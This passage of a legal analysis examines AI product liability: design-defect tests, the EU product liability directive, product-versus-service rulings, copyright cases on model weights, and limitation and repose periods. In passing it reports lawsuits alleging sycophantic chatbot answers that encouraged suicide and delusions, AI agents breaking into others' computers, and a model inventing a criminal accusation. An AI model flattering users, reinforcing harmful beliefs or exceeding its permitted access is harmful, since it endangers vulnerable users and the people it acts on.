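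A single decision to release a model can affect thousands of answers, and people suing OpenAI have built their cases on such decisions. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. The family blames ChatGPT as it was after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, so their complaint concerns a version of ChatGPT and not just particular answers. According to the National Law Review, claimants in a group of similar cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

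Eight state attorneys general made similar allegations when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, but their main charge is that OpenAI falsely told the public its products were safe. The releases therefore serve partly as evidence that those assurances were untrue. In November, four non-profit organisations sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the companies and opens with allegations about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. No court has yet found any of these allegations proven.

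Product law suits the claim that releasing the model was the wrongful act. If a car maker designs a weak brake, an injured driver doesn't need to show that the company did anything wrong on the day of the crash. The evidence about the design is also much the same for every driver, although each must prove that the brake caused their own crash.

### What the release leaves undecided

A release injures nobody until the model produces an answer. This is a weak objection to treating release as the wrongful act in product law, where a defective brake also injures nobody until someone uses it, but the maker is still responsible for having sold it. The objection is close to decisive in defamation, because publication requires a reader and nobody has read an answer about Ms Lind on the day of release.

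Developers can also point to what happens between the release and the answer. The same model may power a homework helper with strict filters and a medical service with almost none. A search engine may add a web page written after the release, and the user chooses the question. In the case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

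Product law partly answers these arguments, because a manufacturer must design for the uses it can reasonably foresee, including careless ones. A firm that offers a chatbot to the general public can foresee that some users will be teenagers in distress. It has a better defence when the harmful element came from a stranger's web page that did not exist when the firm released the model.

Whether the release can be the wrongful act depends largely on whether the product is the set of weights or the whole service. The release of the weights has a clear date, but a court that looked only at the weights would ignore the filters, which may determine whether a dangerous answer reaches anyone. The whole service includes everything relevant to the harm, but it has no single release because the deployer may change part of it every week. For a hosted model, the service is the better choice because it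 is what users receive.

A single defective design can still lead to separate cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. OpenAI faces two suits over the deaths and asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the one before him, arguing that it was too similar to the other, in state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The state case concerns the mother's death and the federal case concerns the suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reported that the judge doubted the outcome of one would resolve the other. His ruling decided only whether the federal case should wait, but it illustrates how much a court must still decide about each injury when two claims blame the same chatbot.

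### How courts decide that a design is defective

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Ordinary users may expect a chatbot to get a date wrong, especially after reading a warning, but they do not expect it to encourage suicide.

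Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. California accepts either test. Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Some false answers cannot be enough to make the release wrongful under the risk-benefit test, because a model that never made a mistake would have to refuse many questions. The claimant has to compare error rates. Suppose a model answers a million questions about medicines each month, and 100 of the answers recommend a dangerous dose. Another month of safety tuning before release would have reduced this to 20, but the model would also have refused 30,000 harmless questions. A court would have to weigh 80 fewer dangerous answers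 against 30,000 fewer useful ones, and would probably also consider how easily people could get the refused information from a pharmacist.

A man who took one of the dangerous doses must then show that the better design would have prevented the answer he followed. It would have prevented 80 of the 100 dangerous answers, so there is an 80% chance that his was among them. That is enough in a civil case, where a claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not. If the tuning had reduced the number only to 60, the chance would be 40% and he would lose, even though the developer had carelessly allowed 40 dangerous answers a month. A claimant who has only statistics therefore needs an alternative that would have more than halved the error rate. Logs could improve his chances if they allowed an expert to run his exact conversation through the alternative model many times.

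American courts normally judge a product's design as of the time it was sold or distributed. For a car, that is the day it left the factory or the showroom. Nobody buys a copy of a hosted model, so the date could be the version's launch, the day the user signed up or the day of the conversation. Shamblin's family avoids some of this difficulty by naming an upgrade. But if the deployer loosened a filter a month later and that let the harmful answer through, a court that judged only the design at launch would be examining the wrong one.

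### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and resolves several of these questions. Article 4 defines products to include software, which the old rules did not. DataGuidance (2024) notes that, according to recital 13, the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, so the new rules include products launched on the 9th. Member states must implement the directive in national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the Union, so a model version first offered there in November 2026 stays under the older rules, even if it injures someone in 2028,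 unless a later change is large enough to count as a substantial modification.

Article 6 allows compensation for only three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

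The directive's list of compensable damage does not include harm to reputation, so Ms Lind cannot use it to recover damages for what readers now think of her, or for a job she lost because an employer believed the accusation. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, she could argue that she had suffered a personal injury, and Article 6 also covers the financial losses that result from such an injury. That would be an unusual claim, since the depression came from words addressed to someone else. She could still sue under national defamation law either way.

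Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to go on learning after release, and when it was placed on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the relevant time is instead when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under the host's control while it is in service, so the court can consider what people were entitled to expect years after release, perhaps up to the day of the injury.

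The defences in Article 11 follow the same approach. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product came on the market. It loses that defence if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It can also plead that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but discoveries made after release also count while it keeps control of the product. For hosted models, the release date therefore matters under the directive for deciding which law applies, but much less for deciding whether the model was safe enough.

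Article 10 of the directive also makes it easier to prove causation when the evidence is statistical. Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The man who took a dangerous dose could use this presumption even if better tuning would have prevented only 40 of the 100 dangerous answers. The developer would then have to show that the answer he received was not one of the 40.

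It is less clear whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or just information, which Recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object. Developers will argue that a chatbot's answers are like the column. Claimants will reply that composing answers is what the software does, and that a firm that tunes it badly has made a mistake in the software itself. The claimants' view seems stronger, at least when they can point to a pattern of dangerous answers and not just one.

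### Product or service

American courts have no such statute to apply to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida considered an app that lets users talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply.

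On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media sites are products. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a driver for the taxi service Lyft, allegedly distracted by the company's app, had hit someone. The court in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea it expressed. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the characters had written about sex and suicide, but others concerned the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms it gave its characters. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

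Conway's distinction gives claimants a reason to focus on the release. They cannot treat the harmful sentence as the defective product, so they have to identify an earlier decision that made it likely. On the separate negligence claim, Conway reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. But the company could have added an age check at any time after the launch, so not every design decision she listed was fixed at release.

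The ruling is persuasive on the distinction but carries limited weight. Conway assumed that the facts Garcia alleged were true, and the parties settled before any decision on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A later court that treats the output as protected speech may find it harder to separate the design from the words.

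The cases against OpenAI will test the distinction in California. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that they be coordinated, initially twelve suits, as California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title reflects the claims, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its filings, and the question was still undecided in May, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

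SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that California's product liability law has traditionally covered tangible products and not services, and argues for changing this. It also describes a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Negligence does not require a product, so OpenAI could persuade a court that it provides a service and still have to defend its design and testing. The claimants would then have to prove that the company was careless, which the consumer expectations test does not require.

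According to press accounts from January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court preferred the service view. A user surnamed Liang had sued an AI company after its chatbot gave him false information about a university and offered to compensate him if the information was wrong. The court held that generative AI was a service for which the company was liable only if it was at fault. It dismissed the claim because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. Liang had suffered no physical injury, so the case is a poor guide to how the court would treat an answer that gave a dangerous dose.

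### What the weights contain

The argument that releasing the model is the wrongful act would be much stronger if the weights already contained the harmful answer at release. Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains particular works, because making or distributing a copy can infringe copyright even if nobody reads it. Two courts reached opposite results within a week of each other.

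In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich regional court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs, even though the weights stored them only as probabilities. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT returned much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It also treated the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as separate infringements and held OpenAI responsible for them, rather than the user. The judgment was open to appeal.

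A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy of its photographs, and that Stability had brought them into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a file of weights could be an infringing copy. But she held that this model was not one, because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

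The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA proved that the model reproduced particular texts almost word for word. Getty had dropped its claim about the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, and did not try to show that its photographs could be recovered from the weights. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it. Together, the cases support a test under which a text is in the weights if the model reliably reproduces it in response to a simple request.

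Regular reproduction of a song is good evidence that the model was trained on its text. Suppose the song has 100 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce the whole song about 90% of the time. If it gives each one a probability of 90%, it will do so only about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that regularly reproduces the song must therefore give each correct token a probability close to 100%, which it could hardly do without having been trained on the text.

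A fabricated accusation is different in most of the ways that mattered in Munich:

| | Memorised lyrics | The false accusation against Ms Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an original to compare with? | Yes, the published song | No |
| Was the text in the training data? | Yes, probably many times | No |
| How often does it appear when users ask? | Almost every time | In 2 answers out of 100 |
| Does the wording stay the same? | Nearly | No, it changes from answer to answer |

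The model's weights give a small probability to the accusation against Ms Lind, and also to a vast number of other sentences that no court would say the weights file contained. A judge who treated every possible sentence as already present would have to hold that the file contained statements that Ms Lind was convicted, that she was acquitted and that she had never been in court.

If hundreds of websites repeat the same false story about a politician, a model may memorise it, as it can song lyrics, and return it nearly every time. The reasoning in *GEMA* would then support a finding that the developer released a file containing the story, but that would not make the release a publication. An unread copy can infringe copyright, whereas a defamatory statement harms nobody's reputation until someone reads it. Courts in copyright cases also examine outputs in their own right. In October 2025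 an American judge let authors proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's answers after comparing two answers with novels by George R. R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

### When release is the developer's last act

An open-weight model runs on other people's computers, so the developer may have no further part in what happens after release. If the developer has done anything wrong, it will usually be in the design or the release.

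A company's control over a model it has released depends on who is running it, as Google's handling of its open-weight model Gemma shows. On 30 October 2025, the American senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive. She complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, had invented an accusation involving a state trooper during an election campaign and given links that did not support it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying that Gemma was meant for developers and that the company had never intended consumers to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them.

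While Gemma ran in AI Studio, Google's computers produced the answers, so Google could be treated as the publisher of each one. If a man instead runs a downloaded copy on his laptop and reads the same accusation, Google has not communicated it to him. The Florida hospital in *Ashraf* had sent the damaging report to the Data Bank, whereas Google supplied a file in which nobody could have read the accusation. A court could extend the rule on foreseeable repetition to Google, but there would be no earlier statement for anyone to repeat. Product law would not easily help the senator either, because the only injury is to her reputation. She might argue that Google was negligent to release a model that so readily produces false accusations of crimes, but a court would have to create a new kind of claim. If the man believes the accusation and tells nobody, she may have no claim against anyone.

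A physical injury is easier to connect to an open release. If the man follows the model's advice and takes a dangerous dose, he can argue that the model's design was defective on the day the developer published the weights. The developer may reply that the man, or whoever supplied his copy, had removed the safety tuning. In the European Union, the developer may also rely on the directive's exclusion for free and open-source software, but only if the software was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing is not enough to qualify, because Article 4 includes products supplied free of charge in the course of business. A university that shares a research model has a much better chance of qualifying than a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

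The directive's definition of control is harder to apply to open weights. A manufacturer keeps control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Google can publish a corrected Gemma at any time, but it cannot install it on the man's laptop. A literal reading might keep Gemma within Google's control for as long as Google could offer a replacement. A narrower reading that required some power over the copies people are using would fit the facts better. Under that reading, Gemma's downloaded weights left Google's control on the day of release, and a court would judge their safety as of that day.

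## When a product claim begins and when it expires

The man who took a dangerous dose may have strong evidence of a defective design and still lose because he sued too late. Many legal systems apply both a limitation period, which starts when he is injured or discovers the injury, and a repose period, which starts when the product is sold or released.

Suppose a developer markets a system in January 2027, and the law requires an injured user to sue within three years of the injury and within ten years of the marketing date. A user injured by a dangerous answer in March 2030 has until March 2033 to sue. A user injured in March 2037 has no claim, because the ten-year limit expired two months before the system produced the answer.

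### Notice without knowledge

Discovery rules differ in how much the claimant must know before the limitation period starts. Under an actual-knowledge rule, it starts when the claimant learns the relevant facts. Under an inquiry-notice rule, it starts when a reasonable person in the claimant's position would have investigated, even if the claimant never did.

In January 2026, a Delaware judge applied inquiry notice to people who blamed their cancers on the heartburn drug Zantac. On 1 April 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly asked manufacturers to withdraw drugs containing ranitidine, Zantac's active ingredient, because of a probable carcinogen called NDMA. In *In re: Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation*, Jones (2026) dismissed 277 cases under Delaware's two-year limit. In 24 of them, doctors had diagnosed the cancer at least two years before the announcement, so the two-year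 period started on the day of the announcement and ended in April 2022, four months before anyone filed a Zantac case in Delaware. The other 253 claimants were diagnosed after the announcement and waited more than two years to sue.

The claimants wanted the court to find out when each of them had learned of the possible link. Jones might well have agreed "on a clean slate", but under earlier Delaware decisions it was enough that the link was public and that a person with a cancer diagnosis could have found it. In one of those earlier cases, people who blamed the drug Seroquel for their diabetes said they had learned of the link from a commercial. The court counted their time to sue from the day of diagnosis, because the drug's label already carried a warning about diabetes.

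The rule lets a court deal with hundreds of cases using two dates for each. It is hard on patients who had no reason to suspect a heartburn tablet, and Jones's reservation suggests that another state could reasonably decide differently. Zantac claimants in Delaware also lost because the evidence of a link to cancer was flawed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link*, but that does not affect the reasoning about time.

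A user who is hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice usually knows at once that he is ill and what the chatbot told him. He may not know that the answer came from a defect that affected many other users. Under Delaware's approach, a regulator's public warning about the model could start the limitation period for his claim even if he never read it. Without a warning, he would have little evidence of the defect to find, because other users' conversations are private.

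Article 16 of the European Union's product liability directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a firm that can be held liable. The last condition could matter a great deal for AI. If a health app runs on another company's model without naming it, the user's time to sue the app's operator may start months before their time to sue the model's developer.

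### Late discovery in the *New York Times* case

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York has applied a discovery rule to the training of AI models. The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. American copyright law allows three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that the claims about its conduct in 2019 and 2020, when it released GPT-2 and GPT-3, were too late. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss those claims or similar ones from other news organisations.

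Stein found nothing in the complaints to show that the publishers discovered the copying in 2019 or 2020, or should have. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that few articles about OpenAI's products existed at the time, and OpenAI could not identify anything that would have prompted the publishers to look for them. Stein also rejected the argument that the *Times*, as a "sophisticated publisher", had a duty to act promptly. The Fashion Law's *New York Times Clears First Legal Hurdle in Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quotes the opinion as saying that copyright holders have no "general duty to police" the internet. General awareness of OpenAI's work in 2020 was not enough either, according to *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* on Eric Goldman's blog, though OpenAI may still produce evidence that the publishers delayed.

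Both Stein and Jones considered what a diligent person would have found. The FDA had told the whole country that a named medicine was suspect, but a newspaper that read about GPT-3 in 2020 would not necessarily have learned that OpenAI had copied the newspaper's articles. The comparison suggests that news about a model's general faults should not start the limitations period for people harmed by AI, but that a public warning about the particular danger might.

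The decision is only a partial guide to product claims, because each copyright infringement creates a separate claim with its own three-year limit for suing. If OpenAI copied an article again in 2022 to train a later model, the *Times* could sue over that copy in 2023 even if its claim over the 2019 copy had expired. A person injured once by a product has one claim, and the maker's later versions do not renew it. Training alone can also start the time limit in a copyright case, because copying can infringe before anyone uses the model, whereas a product claim cannot begin until somebody has been hurt.

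### Continuing harm and continuing wrongs

Under the continuing-tort doctrine, a court treats a connected series of wrongful acts as one wrong, and the limitation period starts only when the defendant stops. If a factory pours waste into a stream every day for years until June 2026, a farmer downstream may be able to sue after that date for the whole series.

The doctrine requires continuing misconduct. If the factory spilled its waste once, in 2016, and the poison is still in the soil, the farmer is suffering continuing harm from one past act, which is normally not enough. Otherwise a claim for a permanent injury would never expire, since a driver who loses a leg in a crash is still without it 20 years later.

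Publishing a model's weights is one past act in this sense, no matter how long people keep using their copies. A hosted model is harder to classify because the deployer's computers keep producing answers. But the wrongs in the series must affect the same claimant, so the man who took one dangerous dose cannot extend his time to sue by pointing to dangerous answers that other users received later. Someone who talked to a chatbot every night for eight months while it encouraged a delusion has a better argument that the conversations formed a single wrong, which ended with the last conversation.

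Ms Lind can also use the doctrine more easily, because every false answer about her harms the same person. If she sues on 1 June 2026, she can claim for all 150 answers if they form one continuing wrong, but for only about 120 if each is a separate wrong. She should not count on the doctrine, because the Fifth Circuit was unwilling to reason this way in *Hyde*, where it treated each credit report as a distinct event.

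A claimant might also argue that the developer's failure to fix a known defect is continuing misconduct. That argument works only if the developer had a duty to fix the defect.

### Old aircraft with new parts

A repose period is harder to apply when the product changes after its sale. The US Congress faced this problem with small aircraft, which owners fly for decades and repair constantly. American manufacturers built 18,000 of them in 1978, but the industry then declined. In his signing statement, published by the American Presidency Project (1994), President Clinton presented the new repose period as protection for manufacturers once an aircraft "has established a lengthy record of operational safety".

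The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars claims against an aircraft's manufacturer if the accident happened more than 18 years after delivery to the first buyer, lessee or dealer. It covers aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were flying a scheduled service at the time of the accident. Because the limit depends on the date of the accident, a pilot who crashes in the last month of the 18 years still has the full ordinary limitation period to sue.

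The act's time limit does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about a relevant fact, and it does not apply to claims by people who were not aboard. If a 30-year-old aircraft crashes, the limit can bar a claim by the owner who was flying it, but not by someone hurt on the ground. A legislature that wrote a repose period for AI could similarly distinguish users from people hurt by someone else's use of a model.

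For a new part, the 18 years start again on the day its installation is finished, whether it replaces an old part or is an addition. The restart applies only to harm that the new part allegedly caused. The reason, according to the pilots' association AOPA, is that owners replace so many parts. The average small American aircraft was about 28 years old when AOPA wrote, but it was really an "old" collection of "new" components.

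Most parts are easy to recognise. In a case documented by Delaware Courts, the claimants argued that a replacement drive for the right-hand wing flap, installed between 1995 and 2001, had failed in flight. They had to show that the drive was a new part and a cause of the damage.

In *Caldwell v. Enstrom*, the part at issue was a flight manual. On 12 January 1997, Brian Caldwell was flying two passengers around Saipan in an Enstrom helicopter. He did not know that the last two gallons of fuel in its tanks were unusable. The helicopter ran out of usable fuel within ten minutes of its destination and crashed, killing him and one passenger and severely injuring the other. Enstrom had first sold the helicopter 23 years earlier, in 1974, so a claim about the fuel tanks was barred. The claimants instead argued that the manual was defective because it did not warn about the unusable fuel, and that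 Enstrom had revised it several times in the past 18 years.

In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corporation*, the trial judge dismissed the case because he thought a revised manual could never count as a new part. Graber (2000) reversed that decision for the federal appeals court. Federal rules require the maker to supply each helicopter with a manual containing the information needed to fly it safely, including any substantial amount of unusable fuel. Graber contrasted the flight manual, which belongs to a particular aircraft and tells the pilot how to operate it, with a general book on how to ski, which is a separate product.

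A revision restarts the 18 years only if it caused the accident. The suit therefore depends on whether Enstrom substantively changed or deleted the instructions about fuel. Rewriting another chapter or changing the typeface would not restart the period. If Enstrom had made no substantive change to the fuel instructions since 1974, the suit would fail, however poor those instructions were. The court did not know what Enstrom had changed, so it sent the case back and told the trial judge to let the claimants amend their complaint.

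Courts have treated maintenance manuals differently from flight manuals, which pilots use to operate the aircraft. Shackelford's *4th Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Ruling* describes a warranty dispute in which the judges drew this distinction. Shackelford's *Is a Maintenance Manual a Part of a Helicopter* describes another case, in which it was the claimant who argued that a maintenance manual was not a part, and the appeal court agreed. The trial court had held that it was a part, which barred the claim because the manufacturer had last revised the manual more than 18 years earlier. Calling something a part therefore helps a claimant only if the part is new.

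### The European ten years

Under Article 17 of the directive, claims expire after ten years. The period starts when the maker places the product on the market or, if the first use comes before any sale, puts it into service. The European Union set a limit because products age and safety standards rise as science and technology progress (recital 57). Unlike the American aviation statute, the directive requires the injured person to start proceedings before the period ends. Someone injured a month before the end has one month to sue, although Article 16 would otherwise allow three years.

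The limit rises to 25 years if someone could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was slow to emerge. Suppose an AI system marketed in January 2027 wrongly tells a builder that an old ceiling board contains no asbestos, and he cuts it up. Asbestos diseases typically appear decades after exposure. If he falls ill in 2050, he can sue until January 2052.

For ordinary goods, EU product law applies "placing on the market" to each item. A toaster first supplied in 2036 gets its own ten-year period for claims, even if it was designed in 2027. A hosted system has no separate copies for each customer. If it counts as one product, someone who signs up in December 2036 for a system first marketed in January 2027 can claim only if they are injured and sue within about a month.

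A substantially modified product gets a new ten-year period, starting on the day the maker supplies it or puts it into service after the change. According to recital 40, if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning causes the substantial change, the new period starts when the change is actually made. Smaller updates leave the original period unchanged.

Product safety law may supply the test for what is substantial. If it sets no threshold, Article 4 requires two things:

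- the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee this in its initial risk assessment;
- the change alters the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Under the looser test in Recital 39, a change in the product's risk profile would be enough. Courts should follow the article, because a recital helps interpret the binding text but cannot replace it.

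### New weights, system prompts and filters

A retrained model could count as a new product, a replaced part or a repair, depending on the case. A model that the developer offers under a new name beside the old one is most naturally a new product. Courts already separate versions for practical purposes. In December 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) paused a publisher's claims about nine models, including o1 and GPT-5, because they were not yet part of the combined litigation. However, that decision was about case management and set no time limits for any version.

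If the product is the whole service, new weights look more like a replacement engine. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has since changed the models behind it several times. If a court treated the service as one product with a ten-year limit and no restart, all claims would expire in November 2032, even those about a model OpenAI had introduced that summer. AOPA's description of an old aircraft fits such a service well, and the aviation statute's rule would be sensible for it. Under that rule, the period for harm caused by the 2032 weights would start in 2032.

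Further tuning that only reduces errors is closest to a repair. If the tuning behind the second version in Ms Lind's example had made dangerous medical answers rarer without adding anything new, the directive would not restart the ten-year period, because the risk would have fallen. But retraining seldom only reduces errors. A version that gives better advice about medicines may also be able to order them, which creates a new hazard.

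A developer could write in its 2027 risk assessment that it will retrain the system every three months and expects its performance to change each time. It could then argue that the exception for foreseen changes covers every later version, so none was a substantial modification. A court should be sceptical, because a developer can expect to retrain a system without foreseeing that it will gain a particular ability.

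Continuous learning would make it hard to date a product's modification. If a system's rate of dangerous answers rose by 2% each month, it would double in just under three years, but no single month would stand out. The problem is less serious for language models whose weights do not change during use, since each new set of weights has a release date.

A system prompt resembles Enstrom's flight manual in some ways. It gives instructions for one specific service, and the software uses it in every conversation. A guide that engineers use to repair the service is closer to a maintenance manual. But Graber relied heavily on the federal rules that require a flight manual, and there may be no similar rule for a system prompt. An output filter is easier to call a part, because it can stop an answer from reaching the user.

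*Caldwell* also shows which edits should matter. If a deployer deletes a line from the system prompt that told the model to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist, the deletion could restart the period for a user who then takes a dangerous dose, but not for one whom the chatbot encourages to drive too fast. Correcting a spelling mistake would not restart the period for anyone. A court should look at the effect of an edit before dismissing it as a change of tone, because the people suing OpenAI blame a flattering manner for serious harm.

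The aviation rule and the directive would treat the same changes differently:

| Change to the AI system | Under a rule like the aviation statute's | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| New weights that also allow the system to order medicines | New period for harm that the new weights cause | Probably a new period, if the developer had not foreseen the change |
| Tuning that only reduces dangerous answers | New period only for harm that the tuning causes | No new period |
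| Deleting the line about pharmacists | New period for harm from wrong doses, if the prompt is a part | New period only if the deletion meets both conditions in Article 4 |
| Correcting a spelling mistake | No new period | No new period |

Under American law, even a small change to a product can restart the time limit on claims, but only for harm caused by that change. The European test for a restart is harder to meet, but the new time limit may apply to the whole product.

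### An injury in 2038

Suppose a developer markets a system in the European Union in January 2027. In January 2032, the developer adds the ability to order medicines, a change it had not foreseen in its risk assessment and that counts as a substantial modification. The system injures a user in June 2038, and she learns all the relevant facts that month. The ten-year period from the original release ended in January 2037, but the one from the modification runs to January 2042. Her deadline is June 2041, three years after she learned the facts, because that comes first.

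Users injured in other years would have different deadlines. The table assumes that each of them also learns everything in the month of injury, that the injury is not latent, and that the new period covers the whole system.

| Date of injury | Deadline without the modification | Deadline with the modification |
|---|---|---|
| June 2036 | January 2037 | June 2039 |
| June 2038 | No claim | June 2041 |
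| June 2040 | No claim | January 2042 |
| June 2042 | No claim | No claim |

If the system ordered the wrong medicine for the user in 2038, the new function caused her injury and her claim is clearly in time. If it instead told her to take a dangerous dose of something she already had at home, advice the 2027 version could also have given, her claim would be too late under the aviation statute's approach, because the new function did not cause the harm.

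The text of the directive favours her. Article 17 applies the new period to the "substantially modified product" and does not require the modification to have caused the damage. Recital 58 calls such products "essentially new". The legislators could have written a narrower rule, as they did in Article 11. That article gives a defence to another firm that modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, but not to the original manufacturer. The other firm can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect.

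The developer can reply that the ten-year period for the old defect has already expired, and that recital 57 describes unlimited liability for ageing products as unreasonable. If each substantial modification renews the period for everything, the period may never expire for a developer that keeps adding functions. This is a fair criticism of the rule but a weak interpretation of the text, and the developer's liability still ends ten years after its last substantial modification. No court has interpreted Article 17 on this point, since the directive does not yet apply to any product.

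If a court did require a link with the modification, retraining would make it hard to prove. A mechanic can point to the part he replaced, but retraining may adjust every weight in a model. An expert could run the user's conversation many times through both versions. If the old version gave the dangerous answer 5 times in 1,000 and the new one gave it 15 times, two thirds of the new version's dangerous answers would be due to the change, and the user could show that the one she received probably was. If the new version gave it only 8 times, the share would be three eighths, and she would need better evidence.

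The user has a harder case if another firm made the change in 2032 without the developer's involvement. Article 8 treats that firm as the manufacturer of the modified system, but the firm can use the defence for unaffected parts if the dangerous advice came from the original system. The developer will say its own period ended in January 2037. In an opinion about an American repose statute, published by the Vermont Judiciary, a court found it "hard to see the logic" of extending one party's liability because of someone else's act years later, at least without proof that the two acts combined to cause the harm. If a European court agreed, the user could have nobody to sue under the directive, less than seven years after she might have thought the system was new.

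## Duties to warn, repair or withdraw after release

The user injured in 2038 might have a claim that does not depend on when the developer marketed its system. If the developer learned in 2036 that the system recommended dangerous doses and did nothing, she could try to sue over that failure, which began only two years before her injury. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, notes that American claimants may be able to avoid a repose period by relying on a duty to warn after the sale. But a developer is liable for doing nothing only if the law required it to act, and product law requires less of sellers after a sale than before it.

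### Four conditions for a duty to warn

The American Law Institute published its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. Under § 10, a seller is liable for harm to people or property if it gave no warning after the sale and a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions are all met:

- the seller is aware of a substantial danger from the product, or reasonably ought to be;
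- the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

States have not adopted this rule uniformly. Smith cites a count of more than thirty states that impose some version of post-sale duties. Bexis (2024), writing from the defence side on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, reports that Illinois rejects even a duty to warn after sale.

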